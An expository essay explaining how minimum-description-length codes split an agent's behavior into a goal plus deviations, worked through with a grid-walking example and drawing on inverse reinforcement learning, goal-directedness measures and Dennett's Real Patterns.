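# Two-part codes for behavior: splitting what an agent does into a goal and its deviations

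## What does it mean to describe behavior as a goal plus deviations?

A two-part code for behavior describes what an agent does by stating the goal it pursues, then listing the actions that the goal does not account for. The agent can be a person, an animal, a program or anything else that acts on what it observes. Researchers use these descriptions to work out what an agent wants and where it goes wrong. They compare descriptions by length, on the idea that a shorter complete description captures more of the regularity in the behavior.

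A walker moves on a grid with walls and four markers, colored red, green, blue and magenta. It takes forty steps, each up, down, left or right, and ends on the red marker. An observer could record the trip as a plain list of moves, or could write "heads for red by the shortest route, except at steps 9, 22 and 31" and add what the walker did at those three steps. Anyone with a map of the grid can rebuild the whole path from either record. The goal record is worth writing only because this walker mostly heads for red, while a plain list would work equally well for a walker with no aim. The goal record also splits the behavior into what looks like purpose and what looks like error. It is harder to tell whether this split reveals anything about the walker or only about the observer's habits of description. The answer depends first on how one measures the length of a record.

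### Counting in bits

The codelength of something is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down in a code that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Two bits can specify one of four moves, so the plain list of forty moves takes 80 bits. When some outcomes are more likely than others, a good code gives them shorter codewords, and the best length for an outcome of probability p is −log2 p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten.

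The link between bits and probabilities runs in both directions, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Short codewords are scarce: there are only two strings of one bit and four strings of two. If codewords are to follow one another without commas between them, their lengths L must satisfy

Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1

which is the same budget that probabilities obey. So every probability distribution corresponds to a code, and every code to a distribution. Fractions of a bit are harmless, because rounding costs at most one bit over a whole message.

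To keep the goal record simple, we assume that every cell has exactly one best move toward red. Naming one marker out of four takes 2 bits. Giving the number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 40, takes log2 41, or 5.4 bits. There are 9,880 ways to choose three steps out of forty, so saying which steps were exceptions takes 13.3 bits. At each exception the walker made one of three wrong moves, and recording all three moves takes another 4.8 bits. The goal record therefore takes about 25.4 bits, compared with 80 for the plain list.

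That sum omits the rule "by the shortest route", which the receiver also needs to turn the word "red" into moves. If the agreed language has a ready-made instruction for finding routes, the rule might take 30 bits, and the goal record is still shorter by about 25. If the sender has to spell out a route-finding program from scratch, at several hundred bits, the plain list is shorter and the observer has no reason to mention red. More trips can make up for a long rule, because the sender states it only once. Over ten such trips, with 30 exceptions in 400 steps, the plain list takes 800 bits and the goal with its exceptions about 208, so the goal record is shorter even with a rule of nearly 600 bits.

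A saving of 25 bits is unlikely to happen by luck. Grünwald shows that under any code, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. If a walker chose every move at random with equal odds, fewer than one in a million trips would produce a path that shrinks by more than 20 bits. This guarantee holds only if the observer fixes the code before seeing the path, because afterwards anyone could devise a code that represents that path with the single digit 1.

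### Model first, data second

The goal record is an instance of a two-part code, a description that first states a model and then states the data with the model's help. In the version that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies to neural networks, the sender first transmits a probability distribution, and a receiver who has it can decode any message written in the matching code. The minimum description length principle, MDL for short, tells the observer which model to send: the hypothesis H that minimizes

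L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the codelength of the hypothesis and L(D | H) that of the data D once the receiver has H. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed the idea for time series, where the number of digits needed to write down a sequence depends on the model one assumes behind it. A crude hypothesis is cheap to state and leaves a lot to correct. An elaborate one can fit every data point and cost more than it saves, like a polynomial with enough terms to pass through every dot on a graph.

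On Rissanen's view, as Grünwald reports it, noise is the bits left over after the model is chosen, and we can never rule out that a different model would reveal a pattern in them. So far, calling the walker's steps 9, 22 and 31 "errors" means only that "heads for red" failed to predict them. The walker may have slipped, or there may have been a puddle in the way.

L(H) depends on the language in which the sender writes hypotheses, and the most general choice is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, proved that for any two general-purpose languages, the two values of K(x) differ by at most a fixed number of bits that does not depend on x. This is because a program in one language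 can begin with an interpreter for the other.

Kolmogorov guessed that the constant would be hundreds of bits for reasonable choices of language, rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would have, for practical purposes, a single value. But a plain list of forty moves on a grid is only 80 bits long, so a disagreement of a few hundred bits is larger than the list itself. Also, no program can compute K(x) for every x. Grünwald's practical advice is to give up some generality and use a weaker language in which one can find the shortest description. The code with four markers and a list of exceptions is such a language, but it cannot express any goal other than a marker.

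Kolmogorov later combined the two ideas. At a 1973 conference in Tallinn, he suggested describing a single string by a model followed by noise and tracking how the two trade off, as Epstein (2024) recounts in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*.

### Goal, planner and residual errors

With behavior, the hypothesis itself has two parts, a reward function and a planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines them most clearly. A policy is the rule for what an agent does in every situation. The walker's policy covers cells the walker never visited, so the forty moves are only a sample of that policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, for instance 1 for stepping onto the red marker and 0 for everything else. (Economists and philosophers more often speak of a utility function, usually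 defined over outcomes.) A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Given the reward for reaching the red marker, a perfect planner returns the policy that takes the shortest route there from every cell. A worse planner might look only three cells ahead or use a faulty map, and all such biases are part of the planner.

Whatever the reward function and the planner together fail to predict goes into a list of residual errors. That gives the master formula for this kind of description:

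total = L(goal) + L(planner) + L(residual errors given goal and planner)

The goal term is the codelength of the reward function. The goal and planner together serve as H, and the residual errors supply the information needed to recover the data from H. Since codelengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, an observer who minimizes the total also picks the most probable combination of goal and planner, given the observed actions and the probabilities built into the code.

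Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made nearly this calculation on a grid with red, green, blue and magenta balloons. Their hypothetical agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a best action at each step, except that it does something else with some error rate ε. They averaged over all values of ε, and for the forty-step walker their formula gives exactly the 25.4 bits counted above. One of their test paths reached the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. A plain list of the 66 moves takes 132 bits, while the goal-based description takes about 104 (converted from natural logarithms). Describing behavior as the pursuit of a goal can therefore save bits even when the pursuit is very clumsy. For a system that chose 100 moves at random, the plain list takes 200 bits and the goal-based description about 208.

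These figures don't include the length of the planner's description. Orseau and colleagues chose the planner in advance, using shortest routes with occasional errors for all four goals. Leaving it out is fair when comparing red with blue, since it would add the same length to both. It slightly favors the goal-based description when comparing that with the plain list.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually fix the planner beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Assuming the behavior is optimal makes the planner perfect and leaves no residual errors to list. Even so, they found that many reward functions fit the same policy,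 and they had to add rules of thumb for choosing among them. Many later methods allow the agent to be noisily optimal, so there are again residual errors to list.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the planner is known, and look for the planner and reward function together. They require the planner, applied to the reward function, to yield the agent's policy exactly, so the third term of the formula is empty and the planner must account for every lapse. This problem is harder, and they argue that its shortest solutions include degenerate ones, built trivially from the policy itself.

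Even if a planner can absorb so much, the goal is still useful, partly for prediction. The plain list of moves doesn't cover a new grid, but if the walker "heads for red", we know which way to expect it to go on any grid with a red marker. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a reward function is usually a much more succinct and robust statement of a task than a policy is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider the same use for AI systems, predicting their behavior in untested situations. They derive bounds on how far past behavior can determine that behavior, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

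*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) gives a similar-sounding result about the state of the world X that an agent brings about, whereas the master formula encodes the agent's actions. Under a model M2 with log P(X | M2) = αu(X) + β for some positive α, maximizing the expected utility u is the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to encode X. If a walker reaches red by an absurd route, the resulting state takes few bits to encode under M2, but the list of moves still takes many bits under the master formula.

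### Which side the planner falls on

The formula has three terms, while "goal plus deviations" has two. Whether to count the planner as part of the goal or part of the deviations depends on what the description is for.

Suppose the walker looks only three cells ahead and keeps wandering into dead ends. An observer who wants to predict its next move will group this short sight with the goal, because both are regularities that hold at every step, and will count only the residual errors as deviation. An observer who wants to help the walker will count the short sight as deviation too, because it is not part of what the walker is after and a helpful guide would correct for it. The deviation term then covers everything in the code except the goal, which means both the planner's departures from perfect rationality and the residual errors. The two groupings have the same total number of bits, so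 we cannot choose between them by total length alone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett met a version of this difficulty long before anyone put it in bits. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how to play against a chess computer too complicated to predict from its program. The opponent's best hope is to assume that the machine has certain goals and certain information, and to work out the most rational move. Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He claimed that treating it as if it had them yields good predictions, and that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. (Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared a dot-by-dot record of a picture with a shorter one that states the pattern and then lists the dots that break it, much like the walker's two records.)

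On its own, "as if" lets us attribute goals very freely. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°, which we can describe as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. Counting bits is stricter, because it requires a goal to shorten the description. A goal can hardly shorten the thermostat's description, because "always outputs 20°" is already about as short as a description gets.

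Dennett also noticed that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person had not heard, did not know, or cared more about something else, and only later question the person's rationality as a whole. In the terms of the formula, they revise the goal, or the part of the planner that holds the agent's information, well before they call the agent irrational. Choosing by bit count follows no such order and selects whichever revision takes the fewest bits.

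## How many bits does a goal cost, and how many does each departure from it?

Orseau and colleagues' formula, which averages over all possible error rates, gives the same total number of bits for the forty-step trip as listing the trip's errors explicitly. The formula's derivation shows how many bits each error adds.

### Errors at an unknown rate

Take a longer trip of 100 steps, with four possible moves, one best move at each step, and ten errors. Suppose the walker errs with probability ε at every step, and an error is equally likely to be any of the three wrong moves. A particular path of T steps with k errors then has probability (1 − ε)^(T−k) × (ε/3)^k. The observer does not know ε, so we average this probability over all values from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each:

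∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(T−k) (ε/3)^k dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^k]

Here C(T, k), or "T choose k", is the number of ways to pick k steps out of T. Taking −log2 of the result gives the codelength:

log2(T + 1) + log2 C(T, k) + k log2 3

The terms pay for the number of errors, their positions, and the wrong moves themselves.

The first term is the same however many errors the walker made. Suppose we draw 101 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is ε, and each of the others determines one step, which is an error if that number is smaller than ε. The number of errors is then the number of draws below the first one. The first draw is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so every count from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101.

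For our walker, the number of errors takes 6.7 bits, their positions 44.0 and the wrong moves 15.9, for a total of 66.5 before rounding. Naming one goal out of four adds 2 bits, so the whole record takes about 68.5 bits, while a plain list of the moves takes 200. (As before, this leaves out the rule for finding routes.) The goal is a tiny part of the record, and nearly all the rest describes where and how the walker departed from it.

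The ten errors take about 6 bits each on average, but each additional error adds fewer bits, because errors are less surprising in a walker that makes many. A single error in 100 steps adds 8.2 bits to a perfect record, while an eleventh error would add only 4.6 to ours. The goal record stays shorter than the plain list up to 63 errors, or up to 42 if it must also include a 30-bit rule for finding routes. Describing a walker by its goal can therefore shorten the record even when the walker is wrong more often than right, since a random mover would be wrong about 75 times.

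Past 75 errors the record gets shorter again. If a walker never takes the best move toward red, its record takes only 167 bits, because avoiding the best move is also a regularity. This happens because ε here is the chance of a wrong move. In the more common "ε-greedy" model, ε is the chance that the agent picks an action completely at random, and that action may turn out to be the best one. As *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) points out, setting ε to 1 gives random behavior in the common model but behavior that works against the goal in this one. Orseau and colleagues chose this definition so that they could compute the integral exactly.

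If the observer had known beforehand that ε was 10%, the errors would have taken 62.7 bits, only 3.7 fewer than with the error-count code. Stating the rate and then using the ideal code for that rate takes 2.9 bits more than the error-count code, because the ideal code still reserves codewords for paths with nine or eleven errors after the sender has said there were ten in 100. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) compares these codes for strings of zeros and ones, along with normalized maximum likelihood, a standard code in more refined versions of MDL. Normalized maximum likelihood takes 50.6 bits for the number and positions of our ten errors, the same as the error-count code to one decimal place. For a trip with no errors, it is about 3 bits shorter than the error-count code.

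### When several moves or several goals fit

On open ground, a walker heading for a marker up and to the right usually has two best moves, and the record has to specify which one the walker took. The full formula therefore adds log2 of the number of best moves at each correct step, and at each error it uses the number of wrong moves available. If all 100 steps offered two best moves, our walker's record would grow from 68.5 bits to 152.6 with the same ten errors. When many moves serve a goal equally well, knowing the goal narrows down the next move less, so even perfect pursuit of it saves fewer bits.

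The figure of 2 bits for the goal depends on the list of candidates. If any cell of a 15-by-15 grid could be the goal, naming one would take 7.8 bits. Orseau and colleagues also allow goals written as programs. A goal whose description is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so naming it takes ℓ bits.

In their experiments, they add up the probability of the path under each of the four goals, with weight 1/4 on each, instead of naming one goal. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves more generally that a code that sums over hypotheses is never longer, up to a constant, than one that names the best hypothesis. With four equally weighted goals, the sum saves at most 2 bits. If red alone fits the path, it saves almost nothing. If red and green lie one behind the other and fit equally well, it saves the one bit needed to choose between them, but the observer no longer gets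 a definite answer.

### Pricing mistakes by what they lose

So far, bumping into a wall costs as many bits as walking off a cliff. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. It chooses action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The number β measures how rational the agent is: at 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. Taking −log2 gives the codelength of an action:

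β × (Q_best − Q(s, a)) / ln 2 + log2 Σ exp(−β (Q_best − Q(s, a′)))

The first term is zero for the best action and grows in proportion to how far an action's value falls below that of the best one. The second term is the same for every action in that situation, including the best one.

Suppose the walker stands at a spot where one move leads toward red, one runs into a wall, one goes back the way it came, and one drops off a ledge it cannot climb back up. We measure value in steps and set β to about 2.08, so each lost step adds 3 bits. A Boltzmann-rational walker then errs 12.3% of the time at this spot. We can give the constant-error model the same error rate, so the two models differ only in the probability they assign to each error.

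| Move | Steps lost | Constant error rate | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward red | 0 | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Into the wall | 1 | 4.6 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Back | 2 | 4.6 bits | 6.2 bits |
| Down the ledge | 10 | 4.6 bits | 30.2 bits |

The choice of noise model can change what the observer concludes. With a constant error rate, going down the ledge counts the same as any other slip. Under the Boltzmann model, encoding that move takes enough bits to name one goal out of a billion, so the observer has good reason to look for a goal that the drop would serve. The two models disagree less on an ordinary grid, where the walker can retrace any step, because a wrong move loses at most two steps.

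The Boltzmann model is a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most current algorithms assume the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal for an objective that also rewards randomness in its choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the model to an agent that is still learning what it values, replacing the true values with the agent's current estimates.

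For tasks with many steps, the observer must also decide how to assume the agent will act later when computing Q. The usual Boltzmann model uses the value of an action followed by perfect play, so a short path along a cliff edge gets a high value even for a clumsy walker. A "soft" version of Q is computed on the assumption that the agent will go on choosing noisily. This lowers the value of the cliff path, so the safe detour takes fewer bits to encode.

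MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the soft version to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. They find the β that best predicts the system's choices and then count how much codelength this saves over treating every action as equally likely. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A random choice between two directions takes 1 bit, and the fitted model needs 0.72, so the goal saves 0.28 bits per choice. A mouse that always went to the cheese would save the full bit. (With only two possible moves, the Boltzmann and constant-error models can describe the same mouse equally well.)

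They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff and a wind that pushes the agent toward it. The agents followed ε-greedy policies, so their noise did not have the Boltzmann form. The measure still fell toward zero as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, as it should. For perfect agents, it also fell when the researchers widened the target region, for the same reason that tied best moves save fewer bits.

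This measure corresponds only to the residual-error term of the master formula and leaves out the bits needed to state the goal and β. Averaging over β has no simple general formula like the one for ε, so a complete code must either encode β or average over it numerically. Doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so behavior alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards and β separately.

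Real errors may follow neither model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, on walking to a goal square on grids of various sizes. The language model always took a best move on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Those mazes have no loops, so there is one best move at each step, and each step takes about 1.45 bits at that error rate, instead of the 2 needed without the goal. The goal is therefore still worth stating, but one error rate for all grids would fit badly.

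A Boltzmann-rational walker would also make more errors in mazes. With the β used above, it errs 1.5% of the time where two moves are equally good and 21% of the time in a corridor with walls on both sides. But most of those corridor errors are bumps into walls, so the Boltzmann model explains the results only if the language model's extra errors were mostly bumps.

Both noise models describe a second experiment less well. Arghal and colleagues placed a key on the grid that opened nothing. The agent still made a best move 97% of the time, but 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. A constant error rate spreads errors evenly over the wrong moves, and a Boltzmann model makes errors less likely the more they delay reaching the goal, so neither gives an error a shorter code for being a step toward the key.

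### Agents and devices

A plain list of moves is a weak baseline for judging the goal record. If a robot turns right whenever it meets a wall, an observer can compress its path without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compared two compressed descriptions. One describes the system as a device, by rules that map inputs to outputs, and the other describes it as an agent, by the function it optimizes.

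Three of Dennett's examples, a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, show how describing a goal compares with describing a mechanism. One could describe the stone as wanting to reach the ground, but that leaves its curved path unexplained, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. For the thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an example of the third case. It plays at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But those words describe only the goal. To predict the network's moves, an observer also needs either a planner that plays Go about as well and in much the same way, or a long list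 of exceptions.

On the balloon grid, a device could respond to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of four balloons) and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible contexts. The observer starts with no idea what the device does in each context and learns from the path. The first move in a new context costs 2 bits, and repeats get cheaper, so ten identical moves in one context cost 8.2 bits instead of 20. The agent description used the error-count formula, summed over the four balloons. The observer gave the two descriptions equal odds at the start, so each bit by which one is shorter doubles the odds in its favor. The results, converted to bits, were:

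| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| A roundabout 66-step route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Following walls | 29 | 66 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

Even for the clumsy route to the blue balloon, the agent description was nearly 17 bits shorter than the device description, which gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 in favor of an agent. For the random path, the observer concluded with 92% probability that the system was a device, although a plain list would have been shorter than either description. This is a weakness of the setup, which made the observer choose between device and agent with no option for "neither".

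The wall-following result depends on the short list of goals, which contained only balloons, so the observer could not consider "it wants to stay near walls". It also depends on restricting the devices. If devices could be arbitrary programs, one of them could contain a route planner and a goal, and the agent description could then be shorter than the device description by at most roughly the length of that planner. The verdict is relative to the sets of goals and devices allowed, as Orseau and colleagues intended. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that behavior can separate agents from non-agents in principle. They prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and environment.

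These 2018 trials were small demonstrations in which the experimenter could steer the system along any chosen path. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) also compared two explanations, but used a trained classifier instead of the calculation. They generated some policies at random and others by solving for randomly chosen rewards, then trained the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a policy a 90% chance of coming from a reward, the odds are 9 to 1, which corresponds to a saving of 3.2 bits. The classifier could also distinguish language models trained on feedback about a few words from those trained on feedback about every word, though this is still some way from identifying a model's goal.

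### Changing goals midway

An agent may also switch goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which models how people infer the goals behind others' actions, allows for this. Orseau and colleagues adopted the idea, using a "switching prior" under which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely as the trip goes on. If the goal never changes, allowing for the possibility adds at most log2(t + 1) bits over t steps, or 6.7 bits over 100 steps. An actual change at step t takes about log2(t + 1) bits, plus the bits needed to name the new goal.

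In one trial, the system headed for one balloon but turned toward the green one before reaching it. With a single fixed goal, the agent description took 133 bits, compared with 93 for the device description. With the switching prior, the agent description took 44 bits, less than half the length of the device description.

For the 100-step walker, recording a change of goal at step 50 would take 7.7 bits, plus 6.7 bits to allow changes at all, for a total of 14.4 bits. Removing three of its ten errors would save 14.8 bits. So if a second goal explained three of the walker's errors, the shortest record would include the change of goal.

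## When does a deviation become part of the goal?

Suppose that eight of the ten errors the walker made in 100 steps were sidesteps around cells in full sun. We can keep counting these sidesteps as errors, or we can write a longer goal, "reach red while keeping out of the sun", which predicts them and leaves only two errors.

The longer goal takes more bits to state. If the language has no word for sun or shade, the sender has to list the sunny cells. Say there are seven of them on a 15-by-15 grid. Giving their number takes 7.8 bits and picking them out of 225 cells takes 42.3, so the detailed goal costs about 52 bits, compared with 2 for "red" alone. (We again leave out the rule for finding routes, and assume it can handle both goals.)

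### Paying once and paying every time

With the error-count code from the last section, and the same error rates over a longer record, the totals are:

| Steps | Goal | Errors | Bits for the goal | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Red | 10 | 2 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| 100 | Red, out of the sun | 2 | 52 | 22.1 | 74.1 |
| 1,000 | Red | 100 | 2 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| 1,000 | Red, out of the sun | 20 | 52 | 179.6 | 231.6 |

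At 100 steps, describing the sidestepping habit in the goal adds 50 bits and saves only 44 on the eight sidesteps, so the shortest record leaves them as errors. At 1,000 steps, the record with the more detailed goal is about 403 bits shorter, so the habit counts as part of the goal.

To find where the two records break even, we need the cost of a single step. In a long record with error rate ε, each step takes on average about

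c(ε) = −(1 − ε) log2(1 − ε) − ε log2(ε/3)

bits. That is 0.627 bits at a 10% error rate and 0.173 at 2%, so the detailed goal saves 0.454 bits per step. It costs 50 bits more to state, and 50/0.454 is about 110 steps. The exact code puts the break-even at about 112.

The sender encodes a goal once but has to encode every error, so any lasting drop in the error rate will eventually save more bits than a longer goal adds. At these rates, a goal 5,000 bits longer would make up for its extra length after about 11,000 steps. If a goal 50 bits longer only lowered the error rate from 10% to 9%, it would need about 1,030 steps to do so. The drop would not last if the seven cells were just places where the walker happened to slip. The walker would soon go straight through them, and each crossing would count as an error against the detailed goal.

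All this assumes that a bit used to describe the goal counts the same as a bit used to describe errors. Orseau and colleagues consider a variant that counts each bit of the goal twice, giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ). They suggest it for comparisons that penalize devices for computing time but don't penalize agents for planning, because almost everything might otherwise look like an agent. Under this variant, the walker's sidesteps would remain errors until about step 222.

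### What the noise model charges for a detour

The totals so far use the constant-error model. The Boltzmann model, again at 3 bits per lost step, gives a different result. A sidestep on open ground loses two steps, one out and one back, so predicting it saves about 6 bits. Predicting all eight sidesteps saves about 48 bits, and the detailed goal falls short by only 2 bits.

Suppose that on two occasions the agent had to drop off the ledge from the earlier example to avoid the sun. Each drop would take 30 bits to encode as an error, so explaining those two alone would save enough bits to offset the list of sunny cells. Under the constant-error model, explaining two of the ten errors saves only about 10 bits, which is far too few. A rare deviation that takes many bits to encode under one noise model can therefore become part of the goal under that model and stay an error under the other.

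Curve fitting works similarly. In Grünwald's example of fitting a polynomial to points, the noise is normally distributed, so the number of bits needed to encode a miss grows with the square of its size. One point far from the curve can therefore justify an extra term in the polynomial when many small misses would not.

### A word for shade

The detailed goal took many bits only because the sender had to list cells. Suppose instead that the shared map shows where the sun falls and the language already has a phrase for "prefers shaded paths". After naming the marker, the sender uses one bit to say whether a preference about routes follows and, if one does, four more to pick it from sixteen. At 100 steps, the record now takes 69.5 bits with the simple goal and 29.1 with the shaded goal.

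The moves are the same as before, but the detailed goal now makes the record 40 bits shorter. The phrase takes 4 bits, and explaining even one of the ten errors would save 4.8. The record doesn't need to include which cells are sunny, because that information is in the map, which sender and receiver had before the walker set off.

Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, which puts the method "in danger of becoming arbitrary". He advises letting prior knowledge of the subject guide the choice of code. An observer who knows that walkers dislike heat has good reason to include a word for shade, while one studying wheeled robots may not.

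The counting itself doesn't limit how far this can go. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, gives a recipe for compressing any finite string to one bit. You build the string into a general-purpose computer so that any input starting with 1 prints it. If the input starts with 0, the machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as usual, so every other description gets only one bit longer. On such a machine, the walker's entire trip could be a one-bit word with no errors.

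Petersen thinks Dennett either missed this problem or chose not to address it. Dennett did address a similar problem in a footnote, where he considered whether someone could compress pictures by naming each one with a single letter. He pointed out that a system with names for all possible pictures of 900 black or white dots needs names about 900 bits long. This rules out giving every picture a short name, but not Petersen's machine, which gives a short name to one favored string and can still describe all the others.

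Petersen answers that small machines are more natural than machines with a long string built in, so we should fix one of the small ones as the standard. He cites the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, which recommends any small universal machine without narrowing the choice further. This rules out the one-bit trip, but it doesn't determine whether an observer's list of sixteen route preferences should include shade, because a language stays small with or without that word.

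### Two observers and one walker

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot record. In *Real Patterns* he printed black bars on a grid of 900 dots and added noise. If 1% of the dots are wrong, listing them with an error-count code takes about 80 bits. At 25% it takes 735 bits, still fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot, but at 50% it takes 905, so the bars no longer help. The test is easy to pass, and several different patterns can pass it on the same data.

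Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of noise. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with an error rate of perhaps 5%. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones points out that Brown has to work hard to calculate each prediction, while Jones can place more bets and may be getting richer. For Dennett, the trade-off depends on how quickly one can spot the pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort one can spare.

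Dennett then applies this to interpreting people. Jones and Brown each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each observer expects some predictions to fail and attributes the failures to noise. When the accounts disagree, each is sometimes right, and there may be no pattern in which one is right that either observer could use to improve. In that case, Dennett argues, a single successful prediction, however dramatic, doesn't show that one account is closer to the truth.

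Dennett concludes that two patterns in Ella's behavior could be equally real, with no "deeper fact" about which one gives her real beliefs, so the choice is up to the observer. He accepts that examining her brain in the moments before she acts would probably favor the observer whose prediction was about to come true. But that means no longer describing her in terms of beliefs and desires, and it relies on details that both observers had agreed to treat as noise.

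The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails, because Jones and Brown make different predictions. He also accepts that some interpretations are wrong. We can recognize them when their defenders need one far-fetched story after another, each of which adds bits to a two-part code. For example, a defender might say that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

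### Can total length settle it?

A realist can reply that we should add the lengths of both parts of each description and prefer the one with the shorter total. McAllister (2026) reports in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a condition of this kind, under which a pattern is real only if no other pattern encodes the data more economically. (They measure economy by "logical depth", which depends on computing time as well as length.) Petersen has a similar rule for physical objects, under which a region of matter forms an object only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to that region. By analogy, avoiding the sun is part of the walker's goal only if the shortest complete record includes it.

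For the walker at 1,000 steps, this reply is convincing. An observer who says "heads for red, with 10% errors" will predict better than chance, but the record will be nearly three times as long as it needs to be. The extra 403 bits come from a regularity that the observer missed. Jones could still say that the simple goal is easier to use, since codelength doesn't include the effort of planning around sunny cells or the harm done by a wrong prediction. That would be a reason to use the simple goal, but it wouldn't make the sidesteps random.

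The rule seems to imply that the walker's goal changed around step 112. A realist would more naturally say that the walker avoided the sun all along, but that the first 100 steps gave too little evidence to justify that claim. On this view, codelength is evidence of where the boundary between goal and deviation lies, and the realist still has to explain what puts the boundary there.

McAllister objects that the most economical pattern depends on the noise around it. Suppose the walker is equally averse to the sun on calm and windy days. On a calm day, its error rate is 10% under the simple goal and 2% under the detailed one, and over 200 steps the detailed goal gives a total code about 40 bits shorter. On a windy day, gusts raise the error rates to 38% and 30%, and the simple goal gives a total code about 9 bits shorter. So the same aversion counts as part of the goal in calm weather and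 as error in wind.

More steps would fix this, since the break-even on the windy day is about 246 steps. McAllister's stronger case is one where someone arranges the other causes so that a bogus pattern gives the shortest record. Random gusts will almost never make its record the shortest by a wide margin. Someone would have to keep pushing the walker toward, say, green, and then the pattern would have a real cause, though one outside the walker. McAllister thinks that every pattern in data has some cause and concludes that all patterns are equally real, which means giving up on finding a boundary.

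He also sees no reason why a set of data should contain only one real pattern. Sea level is about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of gravity, and 0.2 meters higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other because of tides, currents and other local factors. This is a problem for a rule that keeps only the most economical pattern. It is less of a problem for Petersen's rule, because the best description of the sea can use all three patterns, just as "reach red while keeping out of the sun" still includes reaching red.

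Near-ties are harder for the realist. At 100 steps the simple goal won by less than 6 bits, and that lead depends on details of the code that nobody would defend as facts about the walker. We allowed for any number of sunny cells up to 225. Allowing for at most 15 saves 3.8 bits. We also let the sender choose from all 225 cells, though some are walls. If only 165 are open, excluding the walls saves another 3.2 bits. With both changes, the detailed goal wins by 67 bits to 68.5. Both codes are reasonable, and an observer could have chosen either one before the walk began.

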